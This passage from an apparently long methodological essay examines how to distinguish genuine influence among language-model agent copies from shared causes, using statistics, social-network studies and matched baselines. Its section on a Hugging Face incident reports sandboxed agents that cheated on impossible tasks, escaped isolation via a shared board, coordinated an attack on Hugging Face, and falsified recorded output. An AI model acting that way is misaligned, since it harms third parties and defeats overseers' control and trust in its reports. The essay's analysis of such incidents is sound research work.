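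Another criterion, emergence capacity, takes two agents at a time and splits what their current guesses reveal about their next pair of guesses:

I(X_i, X_j; next pair) = U_i + U_j + R + Syn.

U_i is what only agent i reveals, U_j is what only agent j reveals, R is what either reveals on its own, and Syn is what only the two together reveal. The researcher can calculate what each agent reveals on its own (U_i + R and U_j + R) and what both reveal together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so the researcher must also choose a definition of R. If R is the smaller of the two individual amounts, as in one of the paper's robustness checks, Syn is the joint amount minus the larger individual amount. A group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.

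A third measure, I₃, is how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error. The main analysis reduced every guess and error to high or low to limit the bias from short records.

For most of the results below, Riedl subtracted the median score of the shuffled records from each group's real score and tested whether the differences tended to be above zero.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
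|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃ | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Emergence capacity with three levels, time trend removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity with three levels, binary-search baseline removed | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

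Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group show synergy, and that the theory-of-mind prompt turns a collection of agents into a coordinated group.

### Shared feedback or mutual adjustment?

The agents in this game send no messages, but they influence one another through the feedback. If the hidden number is 73 and ten agents each guess 7, they all learn that their total of 70 is too low. If one of them had guessed 11 instead, the total would have been 74 and they would all have learned that it was too high. Because the feedback is the only channel between the agents, once a researcher knows it and an agent's own guesses, the other agents' guesses don't help predict what that agent will do next.

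The tests need to show that the agents do more than respond alike to the same feedback. The practical criterion can't show this, as a smaller game illustrates. Three copies each choose high or low by a fair coin, and the total is too high if at least two choose high and too low otherwise. In the next round, all three choose low after "too high" and high after "too low". The first total predicts the next one perfectly, so it gives 1 bit of information. Each copy's first choice matches the majority 75% of the time, so it gives 0.19 bits about the next total, or 0.57 bits when added across the three copies. Subtracting this from 1 bit gives a criterion of 0.43 bits, well above zero, although every copy follows the same rule and none takes a role that complements the others.

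This score would be significant when compared with logs whose events are in scrambled order, because scrambling separates each total from the feedback that followed it. Shuffling identities would leave the score unchanged, since the three copies are interchangeable. That shuffle can detect lasting differences between agents, but such differences can also arise without the agents adjusting to one another. Riedl gave each agent in the persona groups a different character, and a cautious agent may guess low whatever the others do.

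The paper's two accounts of its time shuffle also differ. In the main text, the shifts preserve each agent's own sequence but disrupt the alignment between agents. In the appendix, the shuffle moves short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which preserves the alignment within each block. A significant result from the appendix's shuffle shows that the order of events matters, which would be true of any group that responds to feedback.

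The agents' written reasoning doesn't distinguish interaction from shared training. One agent with the theory-of-mind prompt expected others to guess 4 or 5, or 7 or 8, and chose 6. But it could not see the others, so it would presumably have reasoned the same way with any partners whose guesses led to the same feedback. Riedl similarly suggests that the agents adjust to the group's total rather than to particular partners. Because he assigned the prompts at random, the large difference in I₃ does show that the theory-of-mind prompt changed how the groups behaved, but the prompt might have changed a single copy's responses to the same feedback in the same way.

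The paper comes closest to separating the two explanations with a coordination-free baseline, a simulated agent that performs exact binary search and ignores the other agents. Riedl removed this baseline behavior from the real guesses and tested what remained. On the practical criterion, synergy across all the groups stayed significantly above zero. But when he measured emergence capacity with three levels of guess instead of two, the overall result was not significant (p = 0.948), and only the result for the theory-of-mind groups was (p = 0.025). Correcting for the three prompts would raise the latter p-value to 0.075.

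He regards this as the stricter test and the theory-of-mind result as the real effect. However, the same groups had p = 0.991 when he removed a time trend instead, which he attributes to the low power of the three-level version. The baseline may also be too simple. GPT-4.1 at temperature 1 doesn't follow binary search exactly, and its ordinary departures from the rule remain in the data after the subtraction. Guesses from real copies of GPT-4.1 that received a recorded series of feedback would be a better baseline, but the log doesn't contain them.

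### Few significant groups and a significant joint test

On the practical criterion, only about 21 of the 600 groups (about 3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce 30. Yet Fisher's method, which tests all the groups jointly by summing −2 ln p, gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. If no group has an effect and the p-values are independent, the sum should be near 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. A joint p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a sum of about 1,650.

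The 21 significant groups can't account for the difference. With the 200 shuffles of the main analysis, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, and each group with that value adds 10.6 to the total. If all 21 groups had that value and the p-values of the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the total would be 1,198, almost exactly what would be expected by chance.

The total could reach 1,650 in two ways. The other 579 p-values may skew low, with a geometric mean near 0.3 instead of the expected 0.43. Or the software may have recorded some p-values as zero, which happens if it leaves out the +1 in the formula for p. A single zero makes the total infinite. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* doesn't explain how the two results fit together.

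If the p-values lie toward the low end, most groups could have a weak effect, though this would normally push more than 5% of them below 0.05. A shuffle that scores slightly too low in every group would produce the same pattern even without coordination. Groups running Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had nearly the same share of significant results, 3.3%, but a joint p-value of 1. So the joint result can depend on the many groups that aren't significant individually. Even a sound joint test would show only that some groups depart from the shuffled records, not that a typical group does. The result for emergence capacity doesn't have this problem, since about 32% of groups were significant individually.

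### The defense of information decomposition

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) defends the general approach. Riedl and Rosas point out that researchers use "synergy" for several different things, such as a team outperforming its members or parts of a network working together, and that nobody can compare or refute claims about synergy without a common definition. They propose that a system's behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

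Researchers don't always need to calculate the full decomposition, which becomes intractable with six or more sources. Simpler measures remain useful, but mutual information alone can't distinguish information that agents share from information they provide only jointly (synergy). The theory also doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, over what interval, or how to define redundancy, and some proposed definitions of redundancy rest on incompatible requirements. Researchers should therefore check each result under several of these choices. Detecting synergy also doesn't identify its cause.

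The vocabulary is useful here, but synergy does not show that the copies interacted. In the earlier example, where a grader records only whether two random answers matched, the answers provide 1 bit of synergy about the record even though neither copy affects the other.

The same example shows that copies with the same weights and the same prompt can provide synergy if they sample their answers separately. Riedl and Rosas's claim that cloned or perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information is therefore true of copies whose outputs are always identical, but not of all copies.

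### Populations that nobody controls

In the guessing game, a researcher at least knows what each agent read. On a public platform, agents choose what to read and whom to follow, and the log omits much of what influences them. Social scientists have long had the same problem when studying people.

The economist Charles Manski described one form of it in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). If members of a group behave alike, the group's average may affect each member, or it may merely reflect what the members do for other reasons. He called this the reflection problem. A simple version for copies is

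y_i = βȳ + γx + u_i,

where y_i is one copy's output, ȳ is the group's average, x is the shared task and u_i is random. In a large group the random parts cancel out, so ȳ = γx/(1 − β). With no influence (β = 0) and γ = 0.8, the average is 0.8x. With strong influence (β = 0.5) and γ = 0.4, it is also 0.8x, so the averages can't show which is right.

Logs of small groups repeating the same task can help reveal influence between copies, because influence makes the group average vary more from run to run. The average of n copies has variance σ²/(n(1 − β)²) across runs, where σ² is the variance of u_i. With β = 0.5, that is four times the variance without influence. But a random cause that all the copies in a run share, such as one search result, would also increase this variance. The variance also can't be measured on a public platform, because the platform is a single run.

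*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas, 2011) examines networks in which people choose their own connections. Homophily is the tendency to connect with similar others, and contagion is influence along a connection. If a hidden trait affects both whom people connect with and what they do later, a friend's past behavior will help predict a person's future behavior even when neither influences the other. Controlling for the person's own past behavior doesn't remove this effect unless that behavior fully reveals the trait. Separating homophily from contagion requires either good measurements of the relevant traits or strong assumptions about how connections and behavior arise.

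Suppose half the agents on a platform have one hidden prompt and half have another, and agents follow only those with the same prompt. At first, every agent writes about money half the time and philosophy half the time. Over a year, the first prompt raises its agents' share of posts about money to 90%, and the second lowers its agents' share to 10%. The chance that two connected agents write about the same topic rises from 50% to 82%, while for two agents picked at random it stays at 50%. A researcher would see connected agents growing more alike while random pairs did not, even though no agent had read another's posts.

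### Chirper and Moltbook

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents. They collected 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow others whose posts already resembled their own. Agents also became more alike after connecting, and the average similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold in a year.

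To check whether the rise in similarity came from the initial descriptions that users gave their agents, Hashemi and Macy looked separately at 4,805 agents that had none. Similarity rose in this group too. They call the result consistent with social influence, which is fair, but it is also consistent with shared causes. Measuring similarity from the moment two agents connect accounts for how alike they were then, but not for a hidden trait that later moves both in the same direction. Looking only at agents without descriptions rules out one such trait, but these agents could still drift toward topics that their model favors, and they could search for posts and read the same lists of trending posts.

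The agents' posts also resembled their initial descriptions less over time, which Hashemi and Macy attribute to interaction. However, each agent had a memory of its own past posts, so it might have drifted just as far alone. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, most of the apparent social effect also appeared in copies that read only their own output.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about Moltbook, a social network with more than two million registered agents. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterward. On average, the agent's writing became no more similar to the post it had commented on. The results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day, which controlled for topics popular at the time.

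Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from votes. They split each agent's posts into successive windows of ten and measured whether the next window moved toward the highest-scoring posts and away from the lowest-scoring ones. They then shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation. Shuffling preserves the order of the posts but breaks the link between each post and its score. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same. They conclude that the agents interact without influencing one another.

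This conclusion is too broad. A comment on a post is itself influenced by the post, since without it the agent would have had nothing to answer. The study measures lasting change in an agent's own later posts, and it could miss some of that change. An agent probably comments when a post resembles what it is currently writing about. Its later posts will become less similar to that post as it returns to its usual topics, which could cancel out a small increase in similarity caused by the post. Comparison with a random post from the same day doesn't control for this, because the agent didn't choose the random post.

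Li and colleagues also found that the average content of posts soon became almost identical from day to day, although individual posts stayed diverse. Agents that never read one another would produce the same pattern. If two posts have an average similarity of s and there are N posts a day, the similarity between two daily averages is about

s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

With s = 0.1, this is 0.53 for ten posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook quickly grew to tens of thousands of posts a day, so its average could have stabilized simply because there were more posts to average.

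The number of accounts may be misleading. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. It cites analyses suggesting that many accounts share one network origin, and that human operators trigger much of the posting, since activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe. If one operator gives a hundred accounts the same prompt and starts them all at nine in the morning, they will post similar things at about the same time, even if they never read one another's posts.

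Brach and colleagues also summarize earlier work in which Moltbook agents shifted toward the kinds of post that attracted votes, which conflicts with the result of Li and colleagues. But the agents could shift this way without responding to votes. The voters are language models too, so agents that drift toward what their own models favor will also drift toward what the voters favor.

### Messages in the Hugging Face incident

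Investigators had much better records of the incident mentioned earlier, in which about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes made contact. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running several models, on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but some made contact on a shared message board, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research and was under contract to METR. Their report draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

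Some of the agents' behavior looks like parallel action. Many began looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, usually because their tasks were impossible. Some had already started on projects that a coordinating agent later tried to organize. Agents had also set up another board about five hours before the main one appeared, so the idea may have arisen more than once.

The attack is hard to explain without messages. It began after one agent made a discovery about Hugging Face and another confirmed it on the board. Hundreds of agents then left other work to take part. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined quickly. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that Greenblatt and colleagues trace to a single coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others,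 which would have been pointless for an agent working alone.

The messages explain why so many agents in this episode turned to the same target within hours, because most of the agents had not found the information in the messages themselves. But the messages don't fully explain why nearly all the agents responded in the same way. Greenblatt and colleagues report that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers" and expected the research to be useful to all of them. The inclination probably came from training and the expectation from having similar tasks, so the high rate of joining doesn't show that the messages were unusually persuasive.

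Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents in the log stopped at the same moment, including many from two batches that had started at different times. The investigators don't know why, and it may have had nothing to do with messages. A chart of activity would look the same whether the agents decided as a group to stop or an outside cause ended many runs at once.

Even these records are imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified some of the recorded output in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators think the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but they say it is hard to be sure without further experiments.

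The analysis covers only agents that used the board at some point. Comparing them with all the other agents would not isolate the effect of the messages, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for a way to cheat and so to find the board. A fairer comparison would be with agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board.

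## How is a baseline of non-communicating copies built?

A researcher who can rerun the copies can observe what they do alone instead of inferring it from a log. The researcher starts the same number of copies on the same inputs, removes every channel between them, and checks how much of the group's behavior still appears. Any other difference between the two sets of runs could also explain the result, so most of the effort goes into matching them.

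### The procedure

Suppose ten copies repair programs and share a folder of notes. A baseline for this group takes six steps:

1. Before running anything, choose one number to describe a whole run, such as the share of copies that rewrite a test.
2. Fix what the copies start with: the exact model version, sampling settings, instructions, documents, tools and stored memory. Allow each baseline copy as many calls as a group member makes.
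3. Remove every channel. Besides messages, this means shared folders, shared accounts, websites that the copies can edit, and scores that depend on what other copies did. Give each baseline copy a private folder in place of the shared one, so that it has the same tools.
4. Test for leaks, for example by hiding a random string in one copy's files and searching the other copies' outputs for it.
5. Run many groups and many baseline sets in random order over the same period, so that a change to the model or to a website affects both.
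6. Reduce each run to its one number and compare the two lists of numbers.

The last step treats each run as one observation, however many copies it contains. Suppose a hundred copies choose between A and B in each of ten runs, and in every run the first copy picks at random and the others follow it. If A wins in seven runs, 700 of the 1,000 copies chose A. A researcher who treats each copy as an independent observation will find this result more than 12 standard deviations from an even split. But only ten random choices took place, and ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as seven to three about 34% of the time.

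The baseline's instructions are hard to match perfectly to the group's, because a group's prompt usually mentions the other members. Baseline copies given the same prompt may wait for messages that never come, but deleting the mention makes the two prompts differ. Running the baseline both ways shows whether the mention affects the results.

Some designs match the two conditions more closely by giving them the same starting point. In *PACE* (2026), for example, the opening answers in each debate are also the first answers in the voting pool, so the two methods differ only in the messages that follow.

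### What each control rules out

A baseline can range from a single answer by each copy to a long run that lacks only the communication between copies. In this table, a factor is "ruled out" if it can't explain a difference in behavior between the group and the baseline.

| What the baseline copies do | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once, from the task alone | The weights and the task | Longer work, other copies' text, replies |
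| Make as many calls as a group member, reading only their own earlier outputs | Longer work and rereading one's own text | Other copies' text, replies |
| Also receive messages that copies wrote in a different run | Reading another copy's text | Replies to what this copy said, or something specific to the run |

Single answers are enough to show that copies agree without talking, but they are a poor baseline for a long conversation. A copy that has talked for 30 rounds has also written a lot of text and read it back. The matched solo control removes this difference.

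Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, show why this baseline is needed. They let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic and measured how far the meaning of each ten-round stretch had moved from the start. The distance grew quickly and then leveled off, although the copies kept using new words. Reddit threads matched for topic and length ranged more widely. The distance followed the same pattern when a single copy read only its own outputs, and Kong and colleagues conclude that interaction may not be necessary for it. Without this comparison, a reader might attribute the narrowing to the copies' influence on one another. Interaction could still make the narrowing faster or stronger.

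If a group differs even from matched solo copies, the copies may have needed to talk to each other, or only to read what another copy had written. To find out which, the researcher can give them messages that copies in a different run wrote at the same stage. These match real messages in style and subject, but their writers can't respond to the reader. If the difference remains, reading such text is enough to cause it. Otherwise, it depended on the replies or on something specific to the original run.

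*Leading the Herd Astray* used a similar substitution with people. Its 12,207 participants chose songs in an online market where the researchers had inverted the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The displayed numbers therefore changed what people chose, even though they didn't reflect what earlier participants had preferred.

### Eight copies and a budget

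Zheng and colleagues included a baseline without interaction and a matched solo control in the budget experiment mentioned earlier. In each run, eight copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-122B acted as a committee. In the Greenfield scenario, the committee divided $10 million among areas such as education and healthcare. In Riverton, it divided $5 million to help a manufacturing firm and its workers adapt to AI. Some copies also received a private brief. Briefs A and B described the same problem but emphasized different values.

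Every copy answered the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire, before and after the discussion. The questionnaire produces five scores between 1 and 5, and a copy's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in them. One copy in Riverton, selected by a fixed rule as typical, went from 3.5 to 2.5 on extraversion and from 4.0 to 3.5 on agreeableness. Its other scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1.5.

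There were six conditions, and the last two columns give the average drift.

| Condition | Briefs | Between the questionnaires | Runs per scenario | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A for everyone | 30 rounds of talk among all eight copies | 7 | – | – |
| C2 | A for half, B for half | 30 rounds of talk within two separate halves | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| C3 | None | The same as C2 | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
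| C4 | A for half, B for half | Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| C5 | None | Nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| C6 | A for half, B for half | 30 rounds of writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

C1 and C2 differ in their briefs and in which copies can talk to which, so Zheng and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from comparing them.

The copies in C5 had no brief and nothing to discuss, but their scores still changed by about a point in total when they answered the same questions twice, because they sampled their answers at temperature 0.7. Copies with briefs seem to have varied less (C4). The main comparison is therefore between briefed copies that talk (C2) and briefed copies that don't (C4).

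In C2, pairs of copies held four six-turn conversations per round, for a total of 720 messages over the run. The solo copies in C6 also made 720 calls. In each round, a solo copy wrote its reasoning about the budget, reconsidered it from another angle, and stated its best current view. Each solo copy had instructions not to address or imagine another person. In each condition, the copies also made 240 calls to update their memories.

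| Comparison | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction against no interaction (C2 − C4) | +0.917 (p = 0.0008) | +0.912 (p = 0.0039) |
| Writing alone against no interaction (C6 − C4) | +0.688 (p = 0.016) | +0.713 (p = 0.008) |
| Interaction against writing alone (C2 − C6) | +0.230 (p = 0.14) | +0.200 (p = 0.39) |

The p-values come from exact permutation tests on the averages of whole runs. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into a set of eight and a set of five. In Greenfield, every C2 run had more drift than every C4 run, so no other division gave as large a difference, and p is 1/1,287.

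Testing whole runs instead of individual copies can change a conclusion. For the difference between C2 and C5 in Riverton, a test on individual copies gave p = 0.002, while the test on runs gave p = 0.0545.

### How much of the drift was social?

Writing alone reproduced 75% of the difference between C2 and C4 in Greenfield and 78% in Riverton. That difference measures the total effect of 30 rounds of discussion, including any effect of producing and rereading more text, so it does not show that the copies' influence on one another caused the drift.

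The remaining difference is not distinguishable from zero in either scenario, but it could be substantial, since the 95% intervals reach 0.484 in Greenfield and 0.514 in Riverton. The average across the two scenarios is 0.215, with a standard error of about 0.11, which suggests a difference but does not establish one. An 80% chance of detecting the differences would require about 18 runs per condition in Greenfield and about 50 in Riverton, if the true differences equal the estimates and runs vary as much as these did.

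Zheng and colleagues also repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, using the saved states of the copies. The difference between C2 and C4 grew to 1.227 in Greenfield and 1.094 in Riverton, which rules out random sampling of answers as the cause. But a C4 copy's context was the same before and after, so its answers couldn't change at temperature zero. A C2 copy's context had gained the results of 30 rounds, and any added text might have moved its answers. The repeated test did not include the solo copies, which could have shown how much the partners contributed.

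The title, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence*, also claims that interaction makes copies dependent, which is different from changing their average drift. If 30 rounds of writing moved every copy's scores by the same amount, with or without a partner, the copies would be as independent as before. Dependence would make copies from the same run resemble each other more than copies from different runs. Zheng and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation of drift, which was no higher with interaction (−0.08 in Greenfield and 0.03 in Riverton) than without it (0.13 and 0.04).

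Zheng and colleagues warn that treating the eight copies as independent could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. This factor (1 + 7 × 0.129) comes from the Greenfield copies that never talked. Their true correlation should be close to zero, so the figure mainly reflects the imprecision of estimates from five runs.

The questionnaire might also miss real dependence. Drift doesn't measure direction, so two copies that always moved in opposite directions would look as similar as two that moved together. The correlation also pools two halves of each run that did not communicate with each other.

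The copies' wording gives better evidence of influence. Every five rounds, Zheng and colleagues asked the copies for their views on the budget and measured how many words they shared. They then subtracted the overlap between the two halves from the overlap within each half. In C3, which had no briefs to create a difference, the result rose from 0.027 to 0.109 in Greenfield and from 0.019 to 0.061 in Riverton. In C2, it rose from 0.059 to 0.087 in Greenfield and from 0.040 to 0.067 in Riverton. Among the solo copies, which had no partners to influence them, it stayed nearly flat in Greenfield and fell in Riverton. This analysis was descriptive, and part of the convergence may be vocabulary that the copies picked up in conversation, though that is also a form of influence.

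The advice to count each interacting group as one observation is still sound, because copies that read one another's messages may depend on each other in ways that a particular questionnaire doesn't detect.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the solo copies with different server settings from the main runs. They matched the number of calls but not the amount of text, because they hadn't recorded how much the C2 copies wrote. The control may therefore overstate what the C2 copies would have done alone if the solo copies wrote more, or understate it if they wrote less.

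The same protocol gave positive average differences between C2 and C4 in five other models, with three runs per condition in each scenario. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so no single model's result could have a two-sided p-value below 0.10. Zheng and colleagues instead counted how many of the five average differences were positive. If there were no effect, the chance that all five would be positive is 1/32, or about 0.03.

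One of the five comparisons is unreliable because the DeepSeek runs with interaction used the model identifier deepseek-chat, while those without it used deepseek-v4-flash. The difference between them could reflect a change of model as well as the discussion. Without DeepSeek, the chance that all four remaining averages would be positive is 1/16, or about 0.06, if each is equally likely to be positive or negative.

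Later tests with eight and five runs gave mixed results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini showed significant differences in both scenarios, and Llama-4-Scout did in Riverton. GPT-4.1-mini drifted only 0.11 points more with interaction in Greenfield and 0.003 in Riverton. GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random, so its results are weak evidence about interaction. None of the additional models had a solo control, so their differences may also come largely from producing more text.

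### Parallel worlds

A better way to detect dependence is to start many groups from the same point and see whether their outcomes differ. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with people in an experiment known as Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers or young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

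The website randomly assigned each arriving participant to one of nine "worlds." In the independent world, which received about 1,400 people, participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. In each of the eight influence worlds, about 700 people also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In the second, with new participants, the influence worlds listed them from most to least downloaded.

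Salganik and colleagues measured how much the outcomes differed between worlds. If m_ij is song i's share of all downloads in world j, its unpredictability is the average of |m_ij − m_ik| over all pairs of worlds j and k. The overall unpredictability, U, is the average of this value over all songs. A song with 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another has a difference of 0.08 for that pair.

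The independent participants needed only one world, since they couldn't affect one another. To get a baseline for U, Salganik and colleagues split these participants at random into two groups of about 700, compared the songs' shares between the groups, and averaged over 1,000 such splits. Outcomes differed significantly more between influence worlds than between these groups, and the difference was larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Almost any result was possible for a song, except that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

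The website assigned participants to worlds at random and every world had the same songs, so taste can't explain the difference between worlds. The worlds differed in their history of earlier choices, which began with a few chance downloads and then affected later participants.

Participants might also have talked outside the website. Salganik and colleagues excluded data from anyone who said a friend had told them about a particular song or band, and used browser cookies to return people to their original world. Any leaks they missed between influence worlds would probably have made those worlds more alike, so the true effect on unpredictability may be larger than they measured. In an experiment with copies, a leak between groups can likewise make them look less distinct than they would if fully separated.

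### The same experiment with 13 models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They ran each of 13 models in one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, or 168,480 agents in total. All the agents in a world ran the same model, but each had its own persona, with an age, gender, country and favorite kinds of music.

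The songs were new, and the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In eight worlds, agents also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the titles appeared in order of popularity (strong influence). The agents exchanged no messages, so they could influence one another only through the counts and, under strong influence, the resulting order of the titles.

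Even without this channel, the agents concentrated on a few songs. Hashemi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song is equally popular and approaches 1 when one song gets everything. The coefficient averaged 0.446 in the models' independent worlds, compared with 0.187 for people. Someone who saw only the hits might conclude that the agents were following one another.

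To measure how far an influence world had moved from the independent one, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)],

where p(i) is song i's share in the influence world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all the songs. It is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. Before calculating it, they added half a recommendation to every song so that no share would be zero.

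The average divergence was about nine times that of people under weak influence and four times that of people under strong influence. GPT-5 nearly matched people under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far.

Divergence alone doesn't prove that agents influenced each other, because the prompts in the influence worlds contained numbers that the independent prompt lacked, and those numbers might change every world in the same way. Unpredictability (U) avoids this problem by comparing worlds that had the same prompt but different histories of recommendations. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239 over the 13 models, compared with 0.0028 for random halves of the independent worlds. The average song's share was 1/48, or about 0.021, so the typical difference between two influence worlds was larger than an average song's entire share.

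In Gemma 3 4B's worlds with strong influence, a song's early luck mattered much more than its appeal to the model. The songs' shares among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among all later agents. The correlation between shares in the influence worlds and in the independent world was only 0.118.

Under weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. Groups of people also corrected themselves more often. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with social influence, downloads in the second half matched the independent ranking better than downloads in the first half, while the models showed no consistent change.

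These comparisons with people are only a rough guide. People heard different songs, decided whether to download them, and could sample as many as they liked. They also favored songs near the top of a list more than most of the models did, which may explain part of their response to popularity under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences.

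The comparison among models is more reliable because they were all given the same songs and tasks. More capable models generally diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between divergence under strong influence and a general capability index. Newer models may therefore be less likely to follow the counts in a task like this one, though Hashemi and colleagues warn that richer messages or social pressure could have stronger effects.

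### Using the spread between runs

A cause that is the same in every run makes replicate groups alike. But influence between copies can make the groups differ, because a chance choice early in one run can lead the whole group in a direction that another group doesn't take.

Suppose groups of 100 copies choose between A and B. Without communication, each copy chooses A with probability 0.5. The share of a group that chooses A has variance 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025 across runs, so its standard deviation is 0.05. In most groups, between 40 and 60 copies will choose A.

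Now suppose that the shares in groups that communicate have a standard deviation of 0.20. If any two copies in the same run have correlation ρ, the formula for correlated averages gives

0.20² = 0.0025 × (1 + 99ρ).

The left side is 0.04, so 1 + 99ρ = 16 and ρ is about 0.15. This ρ describes runs of the same task, so the task's difficulty adds nothing to the spread between runs. It is therefore different from the correlation across questions discussed earlier, which was often above 0.7 for copies that never communicated.

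The test is sensitive because even small correlations have a large effect on the variance in a large group. With 100 copies, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance of the group's share. Ten runs are enough to detect a standard deviation of 0.20, because ten groups of independent copies would have a standard deviation above 0.07 only about 5% of the time. But ten runs are too few to measure the correlation precisely. If the shares are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.07 to 0.53.

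The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how correlated agents' choices were in the model worlds. Hashemi and colleagues found that strong influence multiplied unpredictability by 8.6 on average. If unpredictability grows in proportion to the standard deviation, the variance grew about 74-fold. With 720 agents per world, that increase requires an average correlation of only about 0.10 between two agents' choices.

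Influence can reduce the spread instead of increasing it. If each copy reads a running count and picks the less popular option, every group will end near 50 copies for A, and the standard deviation will fall below 0.05. Discussion might also strengthen a preference the copies already have. If 60% choose A when alone and 95% choose it after talking, the groups will look much alike, but the average will have risen by 35 points. A researcher should therefore compare both the average and the spread with those of the baseline.

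Interaction did not clearly change the spread between runs in Zheng and colleagues' groups. The variance of average drift across runs was 0.47 times as large with interaction as without it in Greenfield, and 4.11 times as large in Riverton. With eight runs in one condition and five in the other, a ratio would have to exceed about 6 to be significant in a one-sided test, so neither result is significant. Kong and colleagues found that separate groups of talking copies stayed close to one another in meaning, though most conditions had only three runs. Strong shared causes would produce this closeness, but the copies in every group might also have influenced one another in the same direction.

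If all the copies in a run see the same search result, the spread between runs can increase just as it does when copies influence each other. Suppose that in half the runs, the search returns a page that makes each of 100 non-communicating copies choose A with probability 0.7, and in the other half, a page that makes the probability 0.3. The variance between runs in the share of copies choosing A is then 0.04 from the pages plus 0.0021 from the copies' separate choices. The standard deviation is 0.205, almost the same as in the example with communication. Anything else that differs between runs but is shared by the copies within each run, such as the model version, would have a similar effect.

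The baseline needs the same structure as the groups, so the researcher runs the non-communicating copies in batches of 100, with each batch sharing a search result, a starting time and a server, as each group does. The researcher then compares the spread among groups with the spread among batches rather than with the theoretical 0.05. If the standard deviation among batches is also 0.205, the spread among groups is no evidence of influence.

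Splitting one independent world in half can't provide this check, because both halves share anything specific to that world. This matters little in Music Lab, because the website assigned people to all the worlds at random over the same weeks. In the repetition with models, several independent worlds would have been a stricter baseline than one. But a hidden difference between worlds is unlikely to explain the result, because unpredictability rose in all 13 models when the agents could see the counts.

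## What does changing a message reveal?

Comparing a group with a baseline of copies that don't communicate can show that communication changed the group, but not which messages mattered, because the comparison is between whole runs. To test a single message, a researcher can go back to the moment before a copy replied, change that message, and generate the reply again.

### The message contrast

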